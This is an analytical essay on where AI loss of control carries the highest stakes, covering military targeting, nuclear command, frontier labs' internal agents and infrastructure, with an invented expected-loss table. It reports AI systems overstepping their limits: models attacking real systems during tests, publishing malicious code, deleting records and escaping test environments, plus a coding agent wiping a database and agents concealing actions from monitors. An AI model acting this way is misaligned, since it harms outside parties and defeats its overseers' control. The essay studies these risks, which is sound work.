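# Is military deployment the highest-stakes setting for AI loss of control?

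## Loss of control and the settings being compared

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers and officials who take the danger seriously disagree about where it matters most. Some point to armed forces, where AI is involved in weapons and nuclear command. Others point to the companies that build the most capable models, or to the spread of AI through the economy.

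### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control has no generally accepted definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term much more narrowly, limiting it to cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that cheats on a test could meet the European definition but would fall far short of the report's.

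For their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate and rated each for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They used these ratings to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

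The mildest form of loss of control is deviation, a lapse that does some harm but is easy to stop. In one of Stix and colleagues' examples, a coding system wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty. An AI system might escalate a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other, causing terrible destruction that stays within a region and eventually ends. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, and the standard example is human extinction. Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took this figure from a 2011 US government threshold for a cyberattack of national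 importance and adjusted it for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight count as bounded and four as strict.

None of the scenarios fell below the line, so Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control proper. That inference is a little hasty, since people who write scenarios seldom imagine small accidents. Counting deviation as the lowest degree of loss of control is more useful for comparing settings, because most of what has happened so far is mild, and Stix and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some small lapses may be early warnings of larger ones. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so their graph cannot represent an event that kills many people and is over in a minute, such as a misdirected missile strike. This weakness matters particularly for armed forces, and Stix and colleagues list such cases among the questions they leave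 open.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, an AI system evades or resists oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or concealing what it has done. In the passive form, people hand over so many complex decisions that their supervision becomes largely ineffective, even though the system doesn't resist it. Most experiments concern the active form. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 of these experiments, on traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating reflects the quality of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. It covers only models available up to mid-2025.

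Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that it is always relative to a person or group and to a level. For example, a drone operator might lose control of a drone while the commander can still call off the mission.

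### Misalignment, unreliability and misuse

People use "loss of control" loosely for several kinds of failure. *Off Target* (2026) separates them most carefully. It is a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank.

An unreliable system pursues the intended task but gets it wrong, as when a chatbot invents a fact. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats such "hallucinations" as reliability failures even when they do serious harm. The military has long dealt with this problem. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. This was a reliability failure because the software had no objective other than interception.

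A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. CNAS gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand edge, because going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin during training.

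Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but a misaligned targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things only gets better at finding them. Testing is also a weaker safeguard against misalignment, because a system with the wrong objective can behave correctly in tests and go wrong only in the field. A misaligned system's actions may also be harder to correct than an unreliable system's mistakes, because they tend to push in one direction and may work against attempts to put them right.

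Loss of control is distinct from both misalignment and unreliability. Stix and colleagues hold that a "pure malfunction", with no misalignment, could cause a disaster if the system had enough access and authority. Conversely, Uuk and colleagues note that people may keep a misaligned system under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

Misuse is a separate category, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants harm. A commander who orders an unlawful strike with a weapon that works as directed has not lost control of it. But misuse can lead to loss of control if somebody deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control, or if an enemy tampers with a model so that it behaves much as a misaligned one would.

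Real incidents are not always easy to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a puzzle that required the model to retrieve a secret string from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation in their written reasoning. Its researchers then re-ran the most serious case from intermediate points, with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls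 the behaviour misaligned, meaning reckless and supported by biased reasoning. Yet it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases, which makes them quite different from the coin example.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can reduce human control to a formality, in which a person still signs off on decisions that the machine's output has in effect determined.

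The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotation is very different from military operations, and the experiment cannot settle how strong the effect would be among trained officers who know that lives depend on the answer. But extra effort and prior trust are common when people work in a hurry with a machine that is usually right, whether in a military headquarters or a software company.

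### Armed forces

"Military AI" covers uses with very different risks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons have dominated public debate for years, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats them as an old concern. The urgent change, according to ARI, is that militaries are bringing modern AI into a much wider range of operations.

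Much of that change involves decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. Maven, the US military's targeting software, is a prominent example. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrates how one might work. A target is about to move, and an analyst asks the system for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in place. The system returns a revised plan, with a warning that the available munition has a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer all rely on that estimate when they weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to bystanders.

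Over 90% of military jobs, and the great majority of military AI applications, are in support roles such as medicine and logistics, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Office tools such as GenAI.mil, which gives US defence staff access to commercial chatbots, also belong in this group. Stix and colleagues count a system that helps an army aim its weapons as a high-stakes use, but not one that transcribes its archives.

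Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published by the Arms Control Association, a disarmament group in Washington, lists its five functions in US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. AI could therefore be used at several points in nuclear operations without anyone giving a machine the authority to launch. The association fears that using AI in nuclear command and control will make miscalculation more likely, as it argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

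### Frontier laboratories

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is a distinct setting because of internal deployment, the company's use of its own models on its own work, often before the public sees them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo Research, gathers the companies' own figures. As of August 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Humans still set the broad direction of research and make the decisions that are hard to reverse, including whether to release a model. But the agents' work includes writing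 research code and preparing the data that will shape later models, so a fault in one generation could pass into the next.

### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long: electricity, water, transport, banking, hospitals, telecommunications and, increasingly, cloud computing. AI may run parts of such a system or only have a way to access it.

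Both sides of the dispute can cite critical infrastructure. Power companies and telephone networks are mostly civilian and outside any military chain of command, which supports those who see the highest stakes outside the armed forces. But armed forces depend on the same electricity, telecoms, ports and railways as everyone else, and the US government's list of critical sectors includes the defence industrial base. A long blackout is a civilian disaster and may also be a military one, so a count of military and civilian risks depends a good deal on how one classifies the grid.

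### The economy at large

The remaining setting is everything else, including offices, shops, clinics, schools and public administration. Adoption is fast but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, with far heavier use in information businesses than in construction or farming. A single error here usually does little damage. The worry is passive loss of control, in which institutions come to rely on AI and people lose the skill or authority to take decisions back. One clinical study found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This is a small effect in one profession, but it shows how people's ability to step in can weaken even when the AI works as intended.

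### Where control is lost and where the harm falls

People can lose control of an AI system in one setting while the harm occurs in another. Anthropic's incidents began in tests that the company ran with an outside partner. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public library from which Python programmers routinely download code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. CNAS (2026), a July paper, reports a similar case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It adds that OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion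 until Hugging Face described it publicly about a week later.

Pistillo and colleagues class a series of incidents from 2026 as the first real-world cases of bounded loss of control, and trace all of them to internal deployment. The label looks too strong for Anthropic's four incidents, since nothing in the company's account suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion. The point about origin holds either way, and it also applies to armed forces, because a flaw that enters a model during training at a laboratory could first do damage in a military headquarters. "Highest-stakes setting" can therefore mean the place where the worst harm would occur or the place where someone would have to act to prevent it, and people in this dispute do not always say which they mean.

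### The main positions

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, writes that "There is no higher stake use for AI than its deployment in warfare". It is mostly concerned about unreliable systems and missing oversight in current wars, and much less about misaligned AI.

Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to operate inside AI companies before they operate anywhere else, and they think the risk of loss of control is highest there.

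Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whose argument Chin and colleagues summarise, describe a gradual, society-wide process. The economy, culture and the state each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work that used to require people.

A narrower claim is that the armed forces adopt new technology too slowly for the military-first fear to be pressing. An August 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, can be used to support this claim. Written by a former Army aviation officer, it describes the barriers that will slow the US military's adoption of AI.

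## How to rank settings by what is at stake

When people call a setting the "highest-stakes" one, they can mean at least four different things, and the winner changes with the meaning.

One way to rank settings is by the worst harm that could occur in each. Nuclear command is at or near the top on this measure, and the main alternative is a frontier laboratory whose future models might escape everyone's control. The measure doesn't account for likelihood, so a setting can rank first because of an event that will almost certainly never happen.

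Another way to rank settings is by the harm a typical failure does. An office chatbot's mistake usually means somebody has to rewrite a memo, while a targeting system's mistake may kill a family. The AI Now Institute's claim that no use of AI has higher stakes than warfare is most convincing by this measure.

"Stakes" can also mean expected harm, the total harm from all failures in an average year. Frequency then counts as much as severity, so a setting with millions of small failures may outrank one with a very rare disaster.

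People may instead care most about harm they cannot undo. Irreversibility is easy to confuse with persistence, which is how hard a harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. Once a missile has struck, there is nothing left to interrupt, but the deaths are permanent. An AI agent that keeps copying itself from server to server could be very persistent but do little lasting damage.

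### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Researchers do not agree on which AI capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore built their *Playbook* around three things that an official can check today. Deployment context combines an environment, such as an intelligence agency, with a use, such as processing reports. Affordances are what the system's surroundings make possible, for example internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with those affordances. An AI system might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. The *Playbook* recommends granting only the affordances and permissions that a task requires.

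How an AI system is used can matter more than where it is deployed. An email assistant is low-stakes if the inbox mostly collects newsletters, but high-stakes if a leak could endanger lives. Stakes also vary by use within an army, so a single ranking for "the military" averages over very different systems. Stix and colleagues therefore rate a targeting system very differently from an archive scanner.

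Stix and colleagues list three environments as especially high-stakes: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They mostly mean that malfunctions there do more damage, not that they are necessarily more likely. Complexity and lack of time can also let malfunctions cascade before anyone responds. The evidence behind the list is thin. Both infrastructure scenarios and one of the two military ones come from a single 2025 blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. AI research has no scenario, and Stix and colleagues infer its place from the attention it receives and from the worry that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. This evidence is enough to justify a warning about the three environments, but not to rank them.

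The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses three very similar factors: criticality, access and permissions. Charlotte Stix belongs to its writing group, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The report's examples of critical environments are energy grids, financial systems and digital infrastructure such as cloud computing. They do not include armed forces, probably because the report defines loss of control strictly, by whether people could ever regain control. Access to cloud computing could help an AI system obtain new computing resources or copy itself elsewhere, whereas access to a missile battery would not.

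### A formula for expected loss

These frameworks identify what makes a failure worse. They offer no way to weigh frequent small failures against a rare enormous one, and the usual tool for that is expected loss. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, define it as the sum, over every possible harmful event, of the event's probability times its severity. To compare settings, it helps to split the probability into parts:

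Expected yearly loss = N × p × m × H

Here N is the number of deployments, p is the yearly chance of losing control in each, m is the chance that people miss the problem until it is too late, and H is the harm that follows. Permissions and affordances mainly affect m and H, while p depends heavily on the model.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can look very unlikely per interaction but very likely per year, so the unit of counting needs care. If each of a laboratory's 30,000 agents had a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control on any given day, there would be about 11 lapses a year on average.

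Every number in the following table is invented. A deployment means one headquarters that uses a targeting system, one national nuclear warning system, one laboratory with its internal agents, or one grid operator. The two military rows count only deaths, valued at $10 million each, so the losses shown represent 20 deaths for the targeting failure and 10 million for the nuclear one.

| Setting | Deployments (N) | Yearly chance of losing control in each (p) | Chance that people miss it (m) | Harm (H) | Expected yearly loss |
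|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting system | 100 | 20% | 30% | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Nuclear warning | 3 | 1% | 0.1% | $100 trillion | $3 billion |
| Laboratory's internal agents | 5 | 50% | 2% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Grid operator | 200 | 2% | 5% | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The laboratories have the highest expected loss. An uncaught failure in nuclear warning would do a thousand times as much harm as one in the next-worst setting. Targeting systems have the most uncaught failures, at six a year, compared with one every five years for the grid, one every 20 years for the laboratories and one about every 33,000 years for nuclear warning.

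Even people who agree on all these numbers could disagree about where to look first. Probabilities are hard to estimate, so a regulator might begin with severity and examine only the settings that pass some threshold. A threshold of $1 trillion would leave only nuclear warning. A regulator who began with probability, and examined only settings with at least one uncaught failure a year, would be left with targeting systems. Gasiola and colleagues make the general point that severity-first and probability-first rules select different systems. In this example, both rules also exclude the laboratories, which have the largest expected loss.

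### Which changes reverse the ranking

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the total. What differs is how far each input could plausibly move.

If the chance that people miss a false nuclear warning rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, nuclear warning moves into first place with $6 billion. At 1 in 100, the figure is $30 billion, six times that of the laboratories. Simply giving officers less time to check could cause a change of this size. At 1 in 100,000, nuclear warning falls to last place with $30 million, and few people would be comfortable with a method that ranked it far below a power company. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, meaning that an extreme harm can look minimal if its probability is small enough.

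Targeting systems are different because some of their inputs are already large. Even if staff missed every lapse, m would rise only from 30% to 100%, which would bring the total to $4 billion and put targeting second. Wider deployment could have a larger effect. If 500 headquarters used such systems instead of 100, targeting would rank first, at $6 billion. Similarly, if four times as many grid operators used AI, the grid's total would reach $8 billion. The yearly figures depend on current adoption, so a few years of rapid growth could change the ranking.

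The laboratories would no longer rank first if their monitoring improved a little. Reducing m from 2% to 1% halves their total to $2.5 billion, which is less than the total for nuclear warning. They would rank last if the average escape did $20 billion of damage instead of $100 billion.

The dollar value assigned to a life matters more than any of these. One of the *Playbook*'s two methods for putting a dollar value on human extinction uses $50,000 a life, a figure from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. Using that value in the table lowers nuclear warning from $3 billion to $15 million and targeting from $1.2 billion to $6 million, while the two civilian rows do not change if their losses are mostly economic. If the same value is used throughout, an AI failure would also have to kill 28,000 people to reach the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control.

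The *Playbook*'s other estimates have a similar tilt. In its war scenario, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and the two sides slide into AI-directed skirmishes. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $5.5 trillion (range $1 trillion to $10 trillion), using forecasts of the trade that a conflict over Taiwan would disrupt. As they acknowledge, this leaves out the direct costs of the fighting. For a scenario in which a security system paralyses American hospitals, ports and government, they scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole country and arrived at $13.3 trillion (range $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion). These estimates don't show that infrastructure failure is more than twice as bad as war, because the ranges overlap heavily and the war estimate leaves out casualties.

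Another easy mistake is to multiply a harm by the probability of a different event. The *Playbook* estimates that a three-month electricity shortage across the United States and the European Union would cost $2.26 trillion. Using that figure in the grid row would give an expected loss of about $450 billion a year, but that assumes such a shortage happens every five years.

### How uncertain the inputs are

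*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies this kind of multiplication to the risk that the United States or Russia launches missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. It uses fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The inputs include the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis between the two countries, and the probability that leaders would respond to a false alarm by launching. The median estimate of the risk is about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.

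The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, even though the warning systems already had decades of history. In the invented table, the highest total is about four times the lowest. Real settings may well differ by more than that, but showing it would require evidence, and there is much less evidence for AI in these roles than Barrett and colleagues had for warning systems.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written by a committee at Congress's request, identifies seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war, including accidental, unauthorised and misinformed ones, and notes that they can interact. Past cases are so rare that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. The committee found the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear", partly because decision-makers differ in their attitudes to risk.

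*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, distinguishes between being unable to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and, more seriously, being unable to list them all. A total based on an incomplete list will be too low, probably by more for a laboratory trying out new kinds of agent than for an air force that has been investigating crashes for a century.

Organisations can also benefit from missing data. Gasiola and colleagues note that, on a strictly frequency-based view, an event that nobody has recorded has a probability of zero. A company can then lower its measured risk by collecting less data, which is one form of what they call "risk hacking". They have civilian firms in mind, but a defence ministry that does not investigate its near misses would lower its measured risk in the same way.

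### When extreme outcomes dominate the sum

The table lists a single level of harm for each setting, but each one has a range of possible outcomes. The worst outcome may account for most of a setting's expected harm even if it is extremely unlikely.

At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Suppose an analyst thinks that the laboratories' internal agents have a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing this. That adds $8 billion to their row, more than everything else in it. A chance of one in a billion would add only $80 million, which hardly matters. No experiment or accident record can show which of these probabilities is right, but the choice between them could decide the ranking. Anyone who thinks that a nuclear war could end in extinction can make the same calculation.

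Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when very large events are common enough to dominate the average. Wars and pandemics are standard examples, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods. Past experience is a poor guide to such averages. In an "80/20" distribution, for example, a fifth of cases account for four-fifths of the total. Estimating its average as reliably as 30 observations allow for a bell curve would take about 100 trillion observations, according to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020).

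The most extreme distributions have no finite average, because the sum used to calculate it grows without limit as larger events are included. The average number of deaths must be finite because the population is. But a decade of small, well-contained AI incidents in a laboratory or an army is still very weak evidence about the average harm, which may depend almost entirely on events that have not occurred.

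### Why the inputs cannot be treated separately

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead when the inputs are correlated. Suppose 19 out of 20 lapses in a laboratory are ordinary mistakes, and monitors miss one in a thousand of these. In the other one out of 20, the system conceals what it is doing, and monitors miss half of these. Monitors then miss about 2.6% of all lapses, and nearly all of the missed ones are concealed. If concealed lapses also do more damage than ordinary ones, multiplying the average m by the average H gives too low an answer.

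The remedy is to make each probability conditional on what came before, as the second volume of the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes. An analyst would estimate how likely people are to miss a particular kind of failure, given how it began, and then how much harm it would do if they missed it. This is more accurate, but it requires guessing many more quantities.

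Deployments may also fail together, for instance because they share a defective model. This changes the harm but not the expected number of failures. In the table, each of the 200 grid operators has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an uncaught failure each year, which makes 0.2 expected failures a year whether they occur singly or all at once. But a blacked-out region can't borrow power and repair crews from its neighbours if they are blacked out too. If failing together made each failure ten times as costly, the grid's expected loss would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and the grid would rank first.

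A related problem is how to classify a loss of control that begins in one setting and does its harm in another. If a flaw from a laboratory's training run causes a mistaken military strike, the deaths could be counted under either setting, but counting them under both would count them twice.

### What a coarser ranking can still do

Hellman, who applied this kind of analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that estimates can be useful even if they are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. A yearly failure rate of 1 in 100 million would call for a very different policy from 1 in 100, and a rough estimate is enough to tell them apart. The National Academies committee also sees value in setting extreme upper and lower bounds and gradually narrowing them.

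Some uses of AI can be ranked without numbers. One outranks another if it is at least as bad on every input and worse on some. A targeting system outranks an archive scanner, even if both run on the same model in the same army, because a targeting error does far more harm and leaves less time for correction. Nuclear warning and a laboratory's agents can't be ranked this way. A nuclear mistake would be worse than most things a laboratory's agents could do today, but the agents probably slip out of control much more often. Anyone who ranks one above the other is judging probabilities, even if they don't say so.

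Harms can be ranked by severity without assigning them a monetary value. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts already do this when they decide that one right outweighs another, and they suggest a coarse scale from low to very high. These grades should not be multiplied, because the step from "high" to "very high" might be a factor of two or of ten thousand. They are better used to rule out uses whose potential harm is too severe. Gasiola and colleagues read the EU's AI Act this way, since it prohibits some uses mainly because of how severe the harm would be. Stix and colleagues apply the same logic to direct AI control of nuclear weapons, which they would reject whatever the benefits and safeguards.

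The formula can also be used to find the probability at which two settings trade places in the ranking. With the invented numbers, nuclear warning ranks above the laboratories once the chance of missing a false warning exceeds 1 in 600. Officers who have worked with warning systems may be able to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, even if they can't estimate it. If they all place it far above or all place it far below, the ranking holds despite the uncertainty.

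Scenarios are useful for identifying safeguards. In the *Playbook*'s blackout scenario, utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and eventually some of them block human intervention. A utility that keeps a manual override its AI cannot disable can interrupt this sequence without knowing the probability of any step.

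## How AI errors reach lethal force

An error in a targeting system kills someone only if it gets past the people and procedures between the software and the weapon. In the formula for expected loss, m is the chance that people miss a problem until it is too late. It depends on what each person in the process checks and how long they have to do it.

### The targeting process

The process starts with collecting intelligence from satellites, drones, radars and human sources, which supply far more than analysts can read. Maven, a program made by the software company Palantir, brings this material together. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven. Analysts can check a summary against the original document, but every check takes up some of the time that the summary saved.

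Somebody then has to decide what an object or building is. Computer vision can mark likely targets in an image for an analyst to confirm or reject. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to show how well the current version works. Analysts may have only minutes to check a missile launcher before it drives away. They may have years to check a barracks, but its file may go out of date in that time.

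The next step is ranking. In the IAPS example, analysts receive an ordered list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. Maven can also suggest which munitions to use and how much fuel a mission needs. Officers can question any entry, but some faults can't be found by checking entries individually. IAPS imagines a system that has learned in training to favour easily confirmed targets over more important ones. Every target on its list would be genuine, so an officer who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

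The targets then go through legal and other human review. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets chosen in advance, and military lawyers examine it. Albergotti's sources say reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Target vetting tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as optional. The commander then decides whether to strike.

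During the strike itself, AI mostly speeds up communication. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which makes the crews safer. A pilot may notice that a target looks wrong and hold fire, but a cruise missile has nobody aboard to do so.

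The last step is damage assessment, in which staff compare what they hit with what they meant to hit. This check has no deadline, and though it comes too late for the people already hit, it can prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is nobody checking the answer afterwards, which he considers more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm.

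### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The last human check on an autonomous weapon comes before the weapon is activated. Suppose an operator releases a weapon to attack any radar it finds in an area over the next two hours. The operator can judge the area, the time limit and the type of target, but cannot know that one of the radars will be next to a clinic. The operator's single approval also covers every attack the weapon makes.

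With decision support, a person approves each strike, and a reviewer who spots one strange recommendation can warn colleagues to expect more. This looks much safer, and US policy reflects that view. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. IAPS calls this reasoning flawed because a system that chooses what a commander sees has already shaped the decision.

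The advantage of decision support depends on how carefully people review each recommendation. An operator who spends an hour planning the release of one autonomous weapon may exercise more control than an officer who approves a hundred recommendations in the same time. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

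### The tempo of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave the 13,000 figure at a conference in September and said Maven had helped make that number possible. About 50,000 people used Maven in January, and more than 100,000 did by September. An opinion piece, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says that US forces carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

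Accounts of the first day differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets that day, while other accounts say 1,000 targets were struck. The difference matters because staff could have reviewed some of the targets later if the software had only proposed them that day, but not if aircraft and missiles had already hit them.

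At such a tempo, the average time available to review each target is roughly the number of reviewing teams, times the minutes each team works in a day, divided by the number of targets that day. The table assumes that work goes on around the clock and that each target is reviewed once. The 5,000 in the last row is a one-day figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from the book *Project Maven*.

| Targets per day | Time per target if one officer on duty approves them all | Time per target if ten teams share the work |
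|---|---|---|
| 342 (the 38-day average) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |

The number of teams isn't public, and the assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that staff had prepared long before. If ten teams spread their review of 1,000 targets over the previous 48 hours, they would have 29 minutes for each. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so if they reject half of what they see, the 14-minute estimate falls to seven.

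Speed matters because small changes in the quality of review add up over 13,000 targets. If 2% of them, or 260, are mistakes, reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes would let 26 through. If haste lowers that share to 60%, 104 would get through with the same software.

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the same concern earlier. Its military has used two systems, Habsora (also called the Gospel) and Lavender, to help produce targets. Habsora recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on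 each before approving a strike, and that they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently. If *+972*'s figures are right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Nobody outside the Israeli military can check either version, so these figures are best treated as an allegation about how cursory review can become.

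### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and other reports go as high as 175. An official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The US military has publicly conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

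The school had once been part of that military compound. New walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

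Several later checks could have caught the mistake. An internet search would have turned up the school, and a scan of Iranian business listings did. A comparison of old and new satellite images would have shown the walls. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison, or whether CENTCOM carried out the optional vetting. The Pentagon had also cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. This detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the administration.

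AI's role is harder to establish. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame and that the site had probably come from a target list built over decades. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry had told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM staff had apparently expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

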